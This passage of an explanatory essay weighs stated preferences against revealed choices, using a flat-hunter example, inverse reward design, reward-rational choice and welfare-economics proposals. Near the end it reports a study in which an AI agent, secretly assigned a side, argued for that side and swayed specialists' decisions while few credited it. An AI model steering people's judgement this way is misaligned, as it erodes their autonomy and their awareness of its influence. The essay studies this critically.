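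Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If people who say they are more likely to move are at least as likely to move as those who say they are less likely, the rate is between 20% and 50%. Information about both groups, such as age, may also narrow it.

The method assumes that the same traits drive a person's answers and actions, and that these traits don't change in between. Criteria drift would violate the second assumption. The method would also fail if renters who hate noise gave the same answers as tolerant ones to seem easy-going. It estimates an average over many people, so it gives the flat-hunter's adviser only a starting point.

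### An instruction as evidence about its author

Joint estimation suits surveys, where many people answer the same questions. The flat-hunter might instead give a letting agent one instruction, such as "go by the commute". Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a similar problem in a 2017 paper on inverse reward design. Suppose an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt paths, and she doesn't consider lava because there is none where she works. If the robot follows her reward function literally in a place with lava, it may drive into the lava.

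Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward function as evidence about what the engineer wants. They assume she chose it because it would lead to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. Applied to instructions, the rule is that

probability of giving an instruction ∝ e^(s × value of the result)

where the value is judged by the person's true criteria, and the result is what following the instruction would produce in the situations she had in mind.

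Suppose the flat-hunter considered only two instructions, "go by the commute" and "go by daylight". If she had P and Q in mind, the first would get her P and the second would get her Q. At scale 5, she would say "go by the commute" with probability 0.77 if commute matters most to her and 0.23 if daylight does. If we start from even odds, hearing "go by the commute" raises the probability that commute matters most to her to 0.77.

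But she may have been thinking of an area where all the flats are about equally bright. Going by the commute there would get her a flat scoring 0.9 for commute and 0.5 for daylight, while going by daylight would get her one scoring 0.3 and 0.6 at the same rent. Even with the daylight weights, she would be slightly better off with the first flat. The probability that she says "go by the commute" is 0.85 under the commute hypothesis and 0.57 under the daylight hypothesis, so hearing it raises the probability of the commute hypothesis only to 0.60.

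A windowless basement beside her office now becomes available. It scores 1 for commute, 0 for daylight and 0.5 for rent. An agent who took her literally would choose it, and so would one who averaged over the two hypotheses, since its expected score is 0.54 and Q's is 0.52. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case among the reward functions it considered plausible. An agent who did the same would choose Q, because Q's worst score is 0.44 and the basement's is 0.30.

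Planning for the worst case protects her from consequences she didn't foresee, but it rules out pleasant surprises. If she had never thought about roof terraces, the agent would have to allow for the possibility that she dislikes them.

### Treating every reaction as a choice

Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan generalised this idea in 2020 under the name reward-rational choice. They treat everything a person does in response to a system as a choice from a set, even if the person doesn't think of it as one. The observer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option would lead to. The logit rule then gives the probability of each response.

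| What the flat-hunter does | What she could have done instead | What each possibility leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Picks Q | Pick P | That flat |
| Says "no basements" | Say something else, or nothing | A flat that fits what she said |
| Says "like Q, but nearer work" | Ask for another change, or accept Q | The changed flat, or Q itself |
| Deletes "daylight" from a list of criteria | Leave it there | A flat recommended from that list |

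This helps because statements, corrections and choices all change the same set of probabilities. If "go by the commute" favours the commute hypothesis by 3.3 to 1, and picking Q favours the daylight hypothesis by the same ratio, the two cancel out. The kind of response she gives can also be informative, since someone who corrects a recommendation when she could have rejected it probably thinks it was nearly right.

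The second column of the table is hard to fill in for anything she says. An observer who shows her two flats knows what the alternatives were, but when she speaks, the observer has to guess what else she thought of saying. If the observer assumes she could easily have mentioned ceiling height, they will treat her silence as evidence that she doesn't care about it, even if she has never thought about it. The same problem arises with the flat she never saw.

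Another problem is that the logit rule treats errors as random. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have applied this rule to comparisons, stated reward functions and ordinary language. They object that people depart from it systematically, for example when the framing of a question affects their answer. Giving each source its own scale accounts for differences in noise, but it doesn't correct a source that is always wrong in the same direction.

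### How much to trust the statement

The flat-hunter said that commute matters most to her. Trust is the probability an observer assigns to this claim after hearing it but before seeing her choices. She then picks Q over P, and later picks the brighter flat from another pair with the same gap in scores. At scale 5, each choice divides the odds that her claim is true by about 3.3.

| Trust in her statement | After one contrary choice | After two | After three |
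|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Suppose a system has to recommend P or Q after a person makes two choices that contradict what she said. With initial trust of 0.70 in her statement, it recommends Q; with 0.95, it recommends P. Her statement and choices are the same in both cases, so the recommendation depends on a number somebody chose before she started. It also depends on how much the system trusts her choices. At scale 20, a single contrary choice would lower its trust in her statement from 0.95 to 0.14.

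Any system that combines the two kinds of evidence contains a number like this, whether or not its designers state it. Wojtowicz and colleagues set one when they decided how strongly participants' edits would count, and Claude's tendency to follow written instructions over past choices implied another.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to trust a person's statements. We can estimate this from her record if we assume that her choices reflect what she wants. If nine of the flat-hunter's last ten statements about flats correctly predicted her choices, trust of about 0.9 seems reasonable. Under the same assumption, a smoker who says she wants to quit but keeps smoking would get a very low score, even if she does want to quit.

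Studies of other people, such as the home-rental experiments by Morris and colleagues, can provide a starting value. But researchers would have to separately measure the probability that the top criterion is correct, because a correlation between reported and fitted weights does not give that probability.

How much to trust a statement should also depend on what it is about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* finds that people's stated priorities for AI answers had, on average, almost no match with text measures designed to represent them, but their requests about length did track how much weight they gave to length. The study recommends judging such reports by their intended use, such as estimating the weight of a concrete feature or predicting someone's next choice. The flat-hunter's "no basements" therefore probably deserves more trust than her remark that she values comfort. The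 study also found that estimates for individuals based on short histories were hard to reproduce, so ten choices are probably too few for a system to learn how much to trust her statements in particular.

The circumstances in which she answers matter too. A rent she names before seeing any flats deserves less trust than one she names with a lease in front of her. An observer can also ask her again a month later. If her answer changes, the observer should trust both answers less, but if it stays the same, she may only be repeating what she said before.

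### When both kinds of evidence are accurate

Using a trust of 0.7 means assuming that there is one fact about what she wants and that her statement may be wrong about it. But both her statement and her choices may be accurate. Whenever she walks into a flat, she may really want light, and whenever she thinks about her life, she may really want to spend less of it on trains. To choose which of these wants to act on, an adviser has to decide which kind of evidence should have authority, and more data wouldn't settle that.

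The question is current in AI research, and Gans and Holden's *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* (2026) raises it from within economics. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that AI researchers have largely adopted the economists' theory of revealed preference "without considering alternatives".

There is a good case for following choices. The flat-hunter will live in the flat and pay for it, and at a viewing she can respond to things she could never have listed. An adviser who overrules her choice for her own good is imposing their view of a good life on her. The blog post *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* describes a common moral practice of using other people's choices to infer what they want, then helping them get it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that an AI system can observe behaviour and that welfare economists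 have studied the approach thoroughly.

The same work nevertheless questions whether revealed preferences should have authority over what AI systems do. It describes satisfying them as a weak proxy for happiness or autonomy, and notes that they give reliable information only about choices people face in real life. Meaning Labs' *Related Academic Work* notes that a seller can misinform people, or change the world so that they need the product. Someone who buys a car because the bus service ended has not shown that she likes driving. The objection about paternalism is strongest when people have good options and know what they are, and weaker when someone else has arranged the options for their own benefit.

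One reason to follow people's reflective statements is that people make plans and try to keep them. If the flat-hunter says, after thinking about it, that she wants a shorter commute and knows that sunny rooms distract her, she has told the adviser how to interpret her choices. She can also give reasons, which others can question and she can revise. Similarly, the owner of the smart pantry would probably want it to follow their stated preference for small bags of crisps rather than infer a preference from the empty bags.

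But reflection can also go wrong, because she may be saying what sounds sensible or being too strict with herself. Her considered view may also depend on when someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticises several methods of learning preferences for assuming that people have a single objective whose authority never changes. Her statement might reasonably guide the first week of her search, when she has seen nothing, and count for less after thirty viewings.

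### Discarding the suspect choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a middle course in 2009. They keep choices as the evidence of what is good for a person, but allow an analyst to discard those made under suspect conditions. In one of their examples, an American visitor to London looks left, sees no traffic, and steps in front of a car coming from the right. We can tell that the visitor misperceived the situation and didn't want to be hit, without needing a theory of true preferences.

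They then call one option unambiguously better than another if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks the second when both are available. Suppose the flat-hunter picked Q after visiting both flats, but picked P on a bus, from listings that didn't show how bright the flats were. Together, these choices give no ranking. But the bus choice is suspect because she lacked information that mattered to her, and if we exclude it, Q is unambiguously better.

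This approach is appealing because the analyst needs a reason to discard a choice beyond disliking its result. The analyst can also conclude that a person has no clear preference if she chooses differently under conditions that all seem sound. An adviser can then leave the decision to her.

One difficulty is that ordinary choices are noisy. If she prefers Q but picks it only 77% of the time, there is a 93% chance that she will pick P at least once in ten tries, and the strict rule then gives no ranking. The other difficulty is deciding which choices are suspect. The conditions that Beshears and colleagues list, such as complexity and limited experience, describe most people's first search for a flat, so discarding every choice made under them might leave none. If analysts discarded only clear misperceptions, they would keep the pantry owner's choice of crisps, since the owner knows what is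 in the bag.

### Standards that fit the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target. They argue that preferences change, depend on context, and come from people's reasons and values. A person may also have values that she can't trade off against one another, so no single score represents them. They therefore think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. They argue that a more general assistant should follow standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on.

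We already expect a letting agent to tell a flat-hunter that a flat is damp, even if she has never mentioned damp, and not to steer her towards the flat that pays the highest commission. We also expect the agent to point out when her choices don't match what she says she wants. The agent can do all of this without working out which of her preferences is the true one.

Standards also protect other people. If a landlord kept rejecting tenants from one ethnic group, a system that learned from those choices would do the same. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* warns that people's preferences can reflect entrenched discrimination, and a system that also used their stated intentions could still act on that discrimination.

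However, a good agent also finds flats that clients like, and so still has to infer what they want. Role standards can limit what a system may do with its inferences and specify how it should handle a conflict, but they can't be used to estimate how much a client values daylight. Someone also has to write the standards, and letting companies, landlords and tenants would probably disagree about how hard an agent may push. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a broad research agenda more than a detailed procedure for settling such disputes.

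### Asking her or settling it silently

When a system notices a conflict, it can apply its trust number silently or ask her about it, for example by saying, "You said commute matters most, but you've twice chosen the brighter flat." Asking is more useful when the system is less certain. After two contrary choices and trust of 0.95, the better recommendation has an expected score of 0.58, and knowing which hypothesis was true would raise that to 0.67. With trust of 0.70, the system is more certain, and knowing would raise the score only from 0.61 to 0.65.

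Her answer is another statement, but she gives it after seeing both pieces of evidence. She can also give explanations that the two hypotheses leave out, such as that she has changed her mind or found a job nearer home. If such answers were right 95% of the time and added new evidence, "commute still matters most" would raise the probability from 0.63 to 0.97, and "daylight, actually" would lower it to 0.08.

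Asking about every conflict would be a nuisance, because many are slips. If commute matters most to her, she will still pick Q over P 23% of the time, but she will make two such choices in a row only about 5% of the time. A system that waited for a second conflict before asking would bother her much less often. It could also skip the question when both hypotheses lead to the same recommendation, or when a mistake would waste only a click.

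How a system asks can influence the answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants didn't know that it had been assigned a side. They chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

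Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. These were technical judgements, and people may hold firmer views about where they want to live. But if a system argued for Q and then asked the flat-hunter what mattered to her, her answer about daylight could just repeat the system's argument.

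If the system settles the conflict silently, it still influences her, because it decides which flats she sees and gives her no argument to disagree with. A better system would describe the conflict without suggesting an explanation, record her answer, and only then offer its own view. For small decisions that aren't worth a question, it could act on its best guess and leave a note she can correct, such as "showing brighter flats first because you chose two".
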